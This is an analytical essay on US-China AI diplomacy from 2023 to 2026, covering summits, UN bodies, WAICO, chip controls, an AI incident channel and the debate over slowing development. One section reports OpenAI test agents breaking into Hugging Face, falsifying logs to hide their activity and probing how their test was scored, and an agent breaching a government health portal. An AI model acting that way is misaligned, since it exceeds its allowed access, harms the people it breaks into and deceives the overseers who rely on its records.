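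The two governments issued no joint text, and their separate accounts emphasized different points. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) focused on safe and trustworthy systems and said that the American side had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), published on the Chinese government's website, reported that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and had protested against American "restrictions and repression".

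Those restrictions were mainly the export controls that keep the most advanced computer chips out of China. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) added that a leading role for the United Nations could sideline the United States. The newsletter Geopolitechs, which translated the foreign ministry's longer account, concluded that the day produced very limited consensus and no material outcome. The governments held no second meeting before Biden left office.

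### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed to develop military AI prudently. The official Chinese summary also included the nuclear point, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. It was unusual for the two governments' accounts to agree on the main point.

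Neither country had to give up much to agree in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither was known to want a machine that could start a nuclear war, and few leaders would choose to hand over such a decision. The United States had already made a broader promise on its own in 2022, to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The Lima wording covers only the decision itself. If an AI system reported incoming missiles and recommended a response, and a president with five minutes to think approved it, the Lima agreement would still be met because a human had made the decision.

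Neither side could check whether the other was complying. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show which software passes warnings to generals. An inspector would need access to the command system, which a nuclear power is very unlikely to give a rival, and technicians could change the software after the inspector left. The chance of detecting a breach is probably close to zero, so the understanding can last only while neither government wants to break it.

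Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He described a longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" about nuclear weapons or AI. He argued that they had to start somewhere, and that a simple principle was a good place to start.

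Lima was still an advance, because China had never made such a statement before, as the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) pointed out. When a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently declined to endorse a document on military AI from a conference in Seoul, he replied that the two countries did not have this agreement at Woodside and now did. Washington had already made a broader promise, so nearly all the change was in China's position. The statement came only four months after Beijing suspended separate arms control talks.

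The temptation to automate may also grow. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation even if a first strike killed the leadership. Its designers reportedly considered making it fully automatic but decided to leave the final step to officers in a bunker. A government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war could face the same choice, with much better software. Ruling out such a system is easier before anyone has built one. A Chinese or American officer who proposed it would now have to contradict what their head of state said in public.

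This is a reasonable case for a small benefit. Neither government is known to have given up a plan because of the Lima statement, so any effect on their behaviour has not been visible so far. AFP reported in *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, published by TAG24, that little further cooperation followed until Trump and Xi agreed on a new AI dialogue in May 2026.

### Leaders, Taiwan and trade

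Every step on AI in these years came out of a meeting between the two presidents, who met about once a year. A White House official said in Radio Free Asia's *Xi and Biden reinstate direct military talks* that Xi had gathered so much power that lower-level diplomacy often achieved nothing. On climate, Kerry and Xie had known each other for years and could get more done between summits, but both had left their posts by spring 2024. American elections could also interrupt progress. Researchers at the Singapore institute RSIS (2024) warned in May of that year that a Trump administration might suspend the AI talks. A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would honour the nuclear understanding, and Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not."

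China suspended talks over Taiwan twice, first in the reprisals of August 2022 and again in July 2024, when it halted arms control talks because the United States was selling weapons to the island. American and Soviet naval officers, by contrast, kept up their reviews of incidents at sea after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, partly because both navies wanted fewer collisions. Chinese officials have long complained that safety rules make it easier for American ships to operate near China's coast, so Beijing gives up less by stopping such talks and can do so to punish Washington over other disputes. Suspending climate talks served the same purpose, and China gave up even less because each country went on with its own energy policy.

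Trade was the hardest problem for AI. Biden told Xi at both Woodside and Lima that he would keep restricting advanced technology that China could use against the United States. Sullivan said the controls covered only a small fraction of trade, but they covered what China most needed to train large AI models. In Lima, Xi listed China's right to development, along with Taiwan, among four "red lines" that Washington must not cross. Under the ozone treaty, rich countries had offered China money and technology in return for restraint. In Geneva, the Americans had nothing comparable to offer, and they asked China to discuss the risks of AI while trying to keep China from buying advanced chips.

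## 2023–2026: Competing purposes for AI in international forums

At the Geneva meeting in May 2024, the Americans raised the misuse of AI and the Chinese protested about access to chips. The two governments have the same argument at larger AI conferences, where dozens of other governments also have a say. They disagree partly because they have different ideas of what AI is for, which they each published in the same week of July 2025.

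### Dominance and development

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by President Trump that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Most of the plan is about removing regulations and speeding up the use of AI at home. Its foreign policy section, archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), proposes selling American chips, models and software as a package to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. To limit what rivals get, officials would explore using location features in advanced chips to track where they end up, restrict more chipmaking machine parts, and pressure allies that sell China what American companies may not.

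The administration also wants to stop adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment". It objects to states benefiting from American effort, rather than from American restraint, and its answer is to exclude them.

Three days later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". Most of its 13 points concern growth, through data centres, shared data, open-source software and training for poorer countries, and only one is mainly about safety. On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, as China Daily reported in *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025).

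| | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Technological dominance | Shared development |
| Offer to other countries | American technology for members of an alliance | Joint infrastructure, laboratories, data and training |
| Advanced technology | Tighter export controls | Fewer barriers |
| United Nations | One of several bodies in which to counter Chinese influence | The main channel for governing AI |
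| Dangers | American government tests for cyber-attacks, weapons and hidden flaws in foreign models | Shared tests, risk information and emergency response |

Calling AI a "public good" is generous. Economists use the term for something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A model that anyone may download comes fairly close, but the chips and electricity needed to run it don't, and the United States has kept its best chips from China since 2022. China would be the first to gain if those barriers came down. It also has AI products to sell, from an industry worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan ($175 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

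The Chinese plan leaves out military uses, while the American one discusses them. On military AI, the two governments differ more in what they publish than in what they do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA, the US government's broadcaster, that China's armed forces want AI to make decisions faster than their enemies.

Both plans include safety work, calling for better tests of AI systems and for research on interpretability, the study of why a model gives the answer it does. The two governments could work together on either without the United States giving up its goal of dominance or China its goal of development.

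### What poorer countries ask for

Developing countries mostly ask for compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models), trained people, and money to pay for both. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments backed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent, to be raised from public, private and charitable sources. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for a global fund of $3 billion. Even $3 billion is ambitious, since the ozone treaty's fund took more than thirty years to receive about $5 billion.

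Sanctions strengthen some countries' demand for access. According to the Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, an Iranian diplomat called for fair and affordable access to computing power and models for all countries, and blamed "unilateral coercive measures" for widening the gap. India faces no such measures, and in February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to protect supply chains for chips and AI from China. Developing countries want access, but they disagree about whom to get it from.

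### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first AI summit was held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at the time. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, signed a declaration that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". No government promised any limits on AI. The British hosts were most concerned about the dangers, but the declaration also supported helping developing countries build up their own AI. China's delegate, Wu Zhaohui, told the meeting that all countries had an equal right to develop and use the technology.

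The UN General Assembly then adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States drafted the March resolution, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China was among its more than 120 sponsors. China drafted the July resolution, on helping countries build AI capacity, and the United States was among its more than 140 sponsors.

In the July resolution, governments supported a fair and "non-discriminatory" business environment. China uses that language against export controls, which the United States was enforcing at the time. The United States could still sponsor the text because such General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding and government lawyers could say that a control based on national security does not discriminate. Both resolutions also left out military AI, the subject on which the two governments had most to lose.

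The agreement was already less complete than it appears from the two resolutions. China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement.

At a conference in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Washington feared the statement would lead to excessive regulation, which Vice-President JD Vance told the conference could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He also warned against partnerships with authoritarian governments. The British government thought the statement gave too little practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

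A year later, the United States signed a declaration at a summit in New Delhi. The Indian hosts had focused the meeting on access to AI and its economic use. The declaration included only voluntary projects, and 86 countries endorsed it, including China and Britain. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, so he evidently did not consider the declaration a form of it.

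### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed, again without a vote, to create two bodies. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who summarise the evidence on AI each year, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for warming. They may not tell governments what to do, and military AI is outside their remit. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Every UN member can take part in the dialogue, but it cannot set rules.

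The United States let the resolution pass, but in February 2026 it voted in the Assembly against appointing the 40 experts. Paraguay was the only other country to vote against, while 117 countries, including China, Russia and most American allies, voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that the UN should not dictate AI governance.

Ideology, in the form of a general hostility to international bodies, explains that vote better than a clash of development goals does. A yearly report by scientists would not have slowed any American company or sent any chips to China. There is also a self-interested reason. Every country has one vote in the Assembly, and most members are developing countries that want access to technology the United States controls. A government in that position may prefer to stop a weak body before it grows stronger.

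### Military AI

A separate series of conferences deals with AI in the armed forces. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use at The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a somewhat more detailed document in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third meeting, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

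The non-binding Spanish text listed 20 principles, such as keeping humans responsible for weapons, having clear chains of command, testing systems properly and sharing information on national oversight where security allowed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Some delegates said bad relations between the United States and Europe had also made countries wary of signing anything.

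The United States and China both stayed out, and competing visions of AI explain little about why. Their officials want quite different things from civilian AI, but their armed forces want much the same things from military AI.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Within a year of China's 2025 proposal, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The next day, Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, a common name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Guterres, who was in Shanghai, said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

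Chinese ministries published a further plan for international cooperation on the day of Xi's speech. The plan covers eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026).

More countries signed at the end of July, including Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, Xinhua reported. The foreign ministry's spokesman said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South. The Russian business site Klerk.ru lists similar tasks, including joint research and the use of AI in industry and medicine. None of these accounts mentions limits on what members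 may build.

*Waico*, a commentary in The Business Times, points out that no G7 or EU country signed in July. The commentary adds that Western governments tend to dismiss the organisation as a show, but argues that the organisation could still influence how AI is used in much of the world without formal authority.

The organisation has thirty-eight members, about a fifth as many as the United Nations. More than 140 countries had sponsored the Chinese resolution on capacity two years earlier, so at least a hundred governments that had endorsed the resolution's aims had not joined the organisation meant to pursue them. Some may only be waiting to see what it does. Others probably want Chinese help without appearing to side with China, since the United States is offering its own technology to countries that join its alliance.

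### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

Shortly before the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit of November 2026, China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, describes WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica.

Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the APEC summit in China on 19 November. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he told the other leaders, using his administration's term for AI, short for "super intelligence" (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He called it "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. His remarks were short, and much of them concerned the American economy (Castillo and Kurtenbach,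 *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026).

Xi had told business leaders the day before that countries should "deepen cooperation in the digital economy and artificial intelligence", according to Gulf News' *Chinese President calls for stronger AI cooperation at APEC CEO Summit 2026* (2026). His reason was economic growth. He called on the leaders themselves to support an "open, fair, just and nondiscriminatory environment" for technology, according to *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026). That wording is close to China's 2024 resolution. He also urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

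The two speeches are less opposed than they sound. Trump rejected regulation by international bodies but accepted that AI has dangers. Xi asked for cooperation but proposed no rule in these remarks that would bind a Chinese company. That same day, all 21 APEC members adopted by consensus a joint declaration and a separate document on innovation, according to *Xi charts new blueprint for Asia-Pacific development at APEC meeting in Shenzhen* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Any member, including the United States, could have blocked them.

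### Common but differentiated responsibilities for AI

Countries at such different levels invite comparison with the climate talks, where the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" (CBDR) gave richer countries heavier duties. So far, mostly academics have suggested applying the principle to AI. Neither national plan uses the phrase, although the Chinese plan includes a call for respect for "developmental differences". People who invoke the principle may be making any of three separate claims, and a government can accept one without the others.

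#### That leading states should limit themselves first

In climate policy this claim rested partly on blame for past emissions, but old AI models do not accumulate as carbon dioxide does. In AI policy it has to rest mostly on capability, because the states that can build the most dangerous systems are the ones whose restraint would reduce the danger.

That gives Togo a good argument but China a poor one. China counts as a developing country in the climate talks, but it is one of the two leading powers in AI. If both leaders belong in the group that goes first, CBDR doesn't settle which of them should move first. If China claimed a developing country's delay, American senators would object much as they did in 1997, and with more reason, since a rival's AI can be a military threat. Neither government offers in its plan to go first.

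#### That leading states should pay for others' access

Most of what developing countries ask for falls under this claim, and China supports it, at least in its statements. China's plan encourages leading countries to help build infrastructure and train people, but does not specify an amount of funding. The American plan also offers access, but as an export to allies, not as an obligation.

The ozone agreement is an imperfect guide for AI because its Multilateral Fund paid factories to switch to less damaging chemicals, so each payment reduced the harm. Paying for AI chips adds to the activity that a safety agreement might later limit. Donors could partly avoid this problem by paying for the use of existing models, in clinics for example, which takes far less compute than training a new frontier model. They could also provide computing from data centres they control, but recipients would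 then depend on a foreign supplier that could cut them off, as India feared with CFC substitutes and Iran complains now.

#### That latecomers should be exempt from limits

An exemption does little damage when harm adds up gradually. If ten small countries together produce 3 per cent of a pollutant, exempting them leaves at most 3 per cent of the problem untouched. Exemptions are riskier when a single accident could be catastrophic. If ten exempt countries each trained one powerful model, and each model had an independent 3 per cent chance of causing a worldwide disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an exemption that was tolerable for carbon dioxide could defeat the purpose of a limit on dangerous AI.

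Latecomers are not building such models, and until they do, exempting them makes almost no difference. A rule based on capability would exempt them without naming them. The European Union's AI Act takes roughly this approach. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, wherever the developer is based. Unlike the 1992 climate annexes, a threshold would apply to a country's developers as they caught up, whether or not their government agreed.

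The compute threshold would need regular revision, though. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²³ in five years, well under the threshold. Latecomers would then be exempt again just as their models became dangerous.

### Did competing purposes block agreement?

The record of the two leading powers is mixed.

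| Decision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| UN resolution on trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Drafted it | Sponsored it |
| UN resolution on AI capacity, July 2024 | Sponsored it | Drafted it |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| Military principles, A Coruña, February 2026 | Refused | Refused |
| Appointing the UN panel, February 2026 | Voted against | Voted in favour |
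| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| WAICO, July 2026 | Stayed out | Founded it |

The two 2024 resolutions are good evidence that states with different purposes can still agree. By then, the United States wanted to stay ahead in AI and was restricting chip exports, while China wanted development and open trade in technology. The two governments wrote both aims into the pair of texts, and each sponsored the other's resolution.

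The later refusals are evidence on the other side, but the main change in between was in the American government. Its signing of the Indian declaration in New Delhi counts against the argument that American purposes changed too, though "dominance" is a blunter aim than the Biden administration's. In February 2026 the same administration voted against the UN panel and then signed the declaration about a week later, with its aims for AI unchanged. The panel belonged to an international body that might one day claim authority, while the declaration consisted of voluntary projects to spread the technology.

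Differing purposes therefore mostly shaped the wording, and distrust of international institutions accounts for more of the American refusals than they do. This conclusion covers only weak texts. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's warning about shallow treaties applies to every entry in the table, because no signatory had to build less, sell more or admit an inspector. The two purposes conflict over compute. A government cannot both tighten controls on advanced chips and remove barriers to technology, and in 2024 the United States and China avoided that choice by sponsoring a sentence that each could interpret in its own way. An agreement on who may have how many chips would leave much less room for differing interpretations.

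## 2026: The United States and China open talks on AI risk

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of its models, which the agents ran on. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. METR, a research group that investigated the attack, concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

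The attack frightened governments less than the Cuban Missile Crisis had. Nobody is known to have died, and neither Washington nor Beijing had any reason to think the other was attacking it. Specialists worried more about a similar accident with a Chinese victim. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it was unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

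The attack also came too late to explain why the two governments were talking. Trump and Xi had agreed on an AI dialogue in May, and Reuters first reported the plans on 21 July, according to Asia Times (2026). OpenAI says it worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The ozone hole also appeared after talks had begun, but it helped persuade governments to accept cuts, whereas the 2026 incidents seem to have changed only the agenda. In September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, listed uncontrollable agents among the possible subjects, along with the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). That same month Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

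### Beijing and Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first American president to do so in nine years. An article from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the meeting with making dialogue on AI more pragmatic. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was more cautious about what the new channels could achieve.

Bessent, who led the American side in the trade negotiations, also handled AI. China Daily reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) that he and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed it at trade talks in New York on 20 September. Having one official in charge of both subjects makes it easier for the governments to trade concessions on one for concessions on the other, but also makes it easier for a quarrel over tariffs to hold up the AI talks.

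Observers disagree about why Washington wanted the dialogue. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times thought the Americans were afraid of falling behind, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought Trump felt free to approve talks because he was confident the United States was ahead. Neither side has offered much evidence, and Trump could have felt both ways at different times.

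Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the American list, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese one.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
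| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Not mentioned |

Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). After the talks he posted that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had agreed. It replied that it "respects the US side's wording" and that everyone could discuss the matter further, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported.

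The name makes little practical difference, since the two texts otherwise match closely. But the governments disagreed about whether they had reached an agreement, much as in the 1962 dispute over how many inspections the Americans had offered. Such confusion would matter more in talks on limiting weapons.

### What an incident channel needs

Neither text defines an "incident". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is also unclear what notice each government would owe the other. Stephen Wu, an investor who wrote to the news agency AFP, asked whether an incident could be a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. The 1963 hotline worked without such definitions because the leaders using it already knew what they wanted to discuss. An AI accident, by contrast, may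 begin inside a company without that company's government knowing about it.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack suggests that even with such a requirement, warnings might come too slowly. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, American officials could have told Beijing almost nothing useful during that week. Companies would therefore have to monitor their agents closely as well as report what they found. A law requiring either would be the kind of new guardrail Trump has been reluctant to add.

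The governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning, but it produces more messages and reveals more about each country's failures. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says both leaders should be told quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

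Someone also has to understand the messages, and Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. They would have to judge whether the other side's explanation was believable, which is difficult because a government that had attacked on purpose could also claim an accident.

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that an intrusion was deliberate. If Washington would call it an accident in either case, its message gives Beijing no reason to change that estimate. But suppose Washington also sends technical evidence that it could always supply after a real accident, but could fake only one time in five after a deliberate attack. The estimate then falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.75), or about 6 per cent.

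The most convincing evidence would probably include logs, details of the model and an account of how the model got in. These details could also help a rival copy the model or repeat the attack. Triolo therefore thinks that whether the channel lasts will depend on how the governments protect sensitive information. Coe and Vaynman described the same problem in arms inspections, but an incident channel can start with very little disclosure because neither country is using it to enforce a limit. Because the agents falsified logs, a government might also pass on false records in good faith.

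Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the September results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He still thought dialogue could help as a confidence-building measure.

The two countries' armed forces are further along with their own talks. In September Beijing revealed plans for a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, and officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss it. Naval officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters. The memorandum was still unfinished in early December, and progress had been slow because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*.

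### What happened in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said the dialogue should prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems.

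Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military AI. According to VOA, none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement, so the only public evidence for it is Bessent's account. By contrast, both governments had recorded the narrower understanding about nuclear weapons, reached in Lima in 2024, in their own summaries.

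Bessent's account is also imprecise. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an attack and a drone then chose its own targets, the order would satisfy the second rule even though the drone's choices would break the first. A government that wanted autonomous weapons could therefore accept the second rule.

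Even a clear rule might not keep people in charge. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments defined which decisions humans had to make. He added that there were still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, and wanted this work done before "paying a terrible price". The nuclear declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen the same day also omitted human control.

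It is unclear whether the promised November round of the AI dialogue took place. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" might simply be the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the two governments kept their promise only technically, with a short conversation that also covered trade, Iran and farm exports. Neither government is known to have published an account of a separate session between AI officials. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University had said the realistic aim was only to begin discussing how each country saw the risks and what it could do about them at home.

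The leaders are due to meet for a fourth time on 14 and 15 December at the Group of 20 (G20) summit, which Trump is hosting at his golf resort near Miami (WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026)). Washington has narrowed the summit's agenda to economic priorities, according to a Reuters report in Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026). Trump and Xi also have to settle planned tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that ends on 10 January 2027, so they may have little time for AI.

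### New chip controls

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. Renting had been a way around the export controls, because a company in Shanghai could train a model on chips in another country without importing any.

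Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy was still the H200, a second-tier product from the American company Nvidia, and that buying it required a licence. He added that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips, though he thought they were "probably many years behind". Before the September summit, Chinese commentators had predicted that more controls would push the country towards self-sufficiency. The low orders fit that prediction, but they do not show whether Chinese chips can replace American ones for training the most capable models.

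China did not break off the leaders' talks over the new restrictions. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that both leaders sounded upbeat despite new friction over chips. In 2022 and 2024, China had suspended other talks to punish the United States over Taiwan. It may now value the AI dialogue more than those earlier talks, but it also had tariffs to negotiate and a summit to host, and either is enough to explain why it kept talking.

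### Who should slow down first

In July 2026 an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" argued for slower development of the most advanced AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, followed in September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to match it. Anthropic did not offer to slow down alone, which might put it behind its competitors in a way that admitting evaluators would not.

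Other insiders and some politicians joined the argument in November. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly more capable superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

The Trump administration's main objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. In June, Bessent called this America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). In November he said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American companies to keep their lead. On this view, slowing down would make the United States less safe.

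China did not want a slowdown either. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the September summit that the two countries should respect each other's development paths and that neither should seek absolute advantage (*Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, from a China Watch supplement in the Los Angeles Times, not the paper's own reporting). A country that is behind has reason to distrust a proposal for a joint slowdown.

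Suppose the best American models score 100 on some measure of ability and improve by 10 points a month, while the best Chinese models score 60 and improve by 12. These figures are invented. The table shows how long China would take to catch up if either country halved its pace.

| | China keeps its pace | China halves its pace |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps its pace | 20 months | Never |
| United States halves its pace | About 6 months | 40 months |

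If the two governments care only about who is ahead, neither should slow down, whatever the other does. Even a perfectly verified, equal slowdown would double the time China spent in second place. Beijing would therefore have reason to accept one only if it thought faster development was dangerous enough to justify the delay, or if it received something in return. McGuire thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes the delay a bigger drawback for Beijing.

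The size of the American lead also matters. If Bessent is right that Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, the United States may be able to slow down for a while and still stay ahead. American officials could reply that China is closer behind in models than in chips. Washington could offer China better access to chips in return for restraint, but that would give up part of the American advantage.

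## Which precedent AI resembles, agreement by agreement

The United States and China have agreed to tell each other about AI incidents, but neither has offered to slow down. People who want them to go further usually look for a precedent but disagree about which one fits. Some compare AI to nuclear weapons, others to CFCs or fossil fuels, and some think all three comparisons are misleading.

### Four positions

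The nuclear comparison is the most common in work on catastrophic risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They point out that both technologies have civilian and military uses, matter to the balance of power and could cause a global catastrophe, and that very few states lead in either. Some also compare the advanced chips that train AI models to the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, because both are physical inputs that few places can produce, so governments can try to control them.

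Critics reply that people can use AI for almost anything, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow kind of weapon. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, points out that governments have kept tight control of nuclear weapons, but private companies build AI, and others can copy much of it fairly easily once someone has paid for the first version. No AI disaster has alarmed all governments as Hiroshima did.

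Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful even where the resemblance is poor. For example, strategists have adapted the idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back because its rival could sabotage its AI projects. Finding that a nuclear method would fail for AI is also a lesson. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but a weak reason to expect AI diplomacy to follow the same course. The 43 works also don't show broad support for the comparison, because Hatz searched only for works that use nuclear history to make recommendations.

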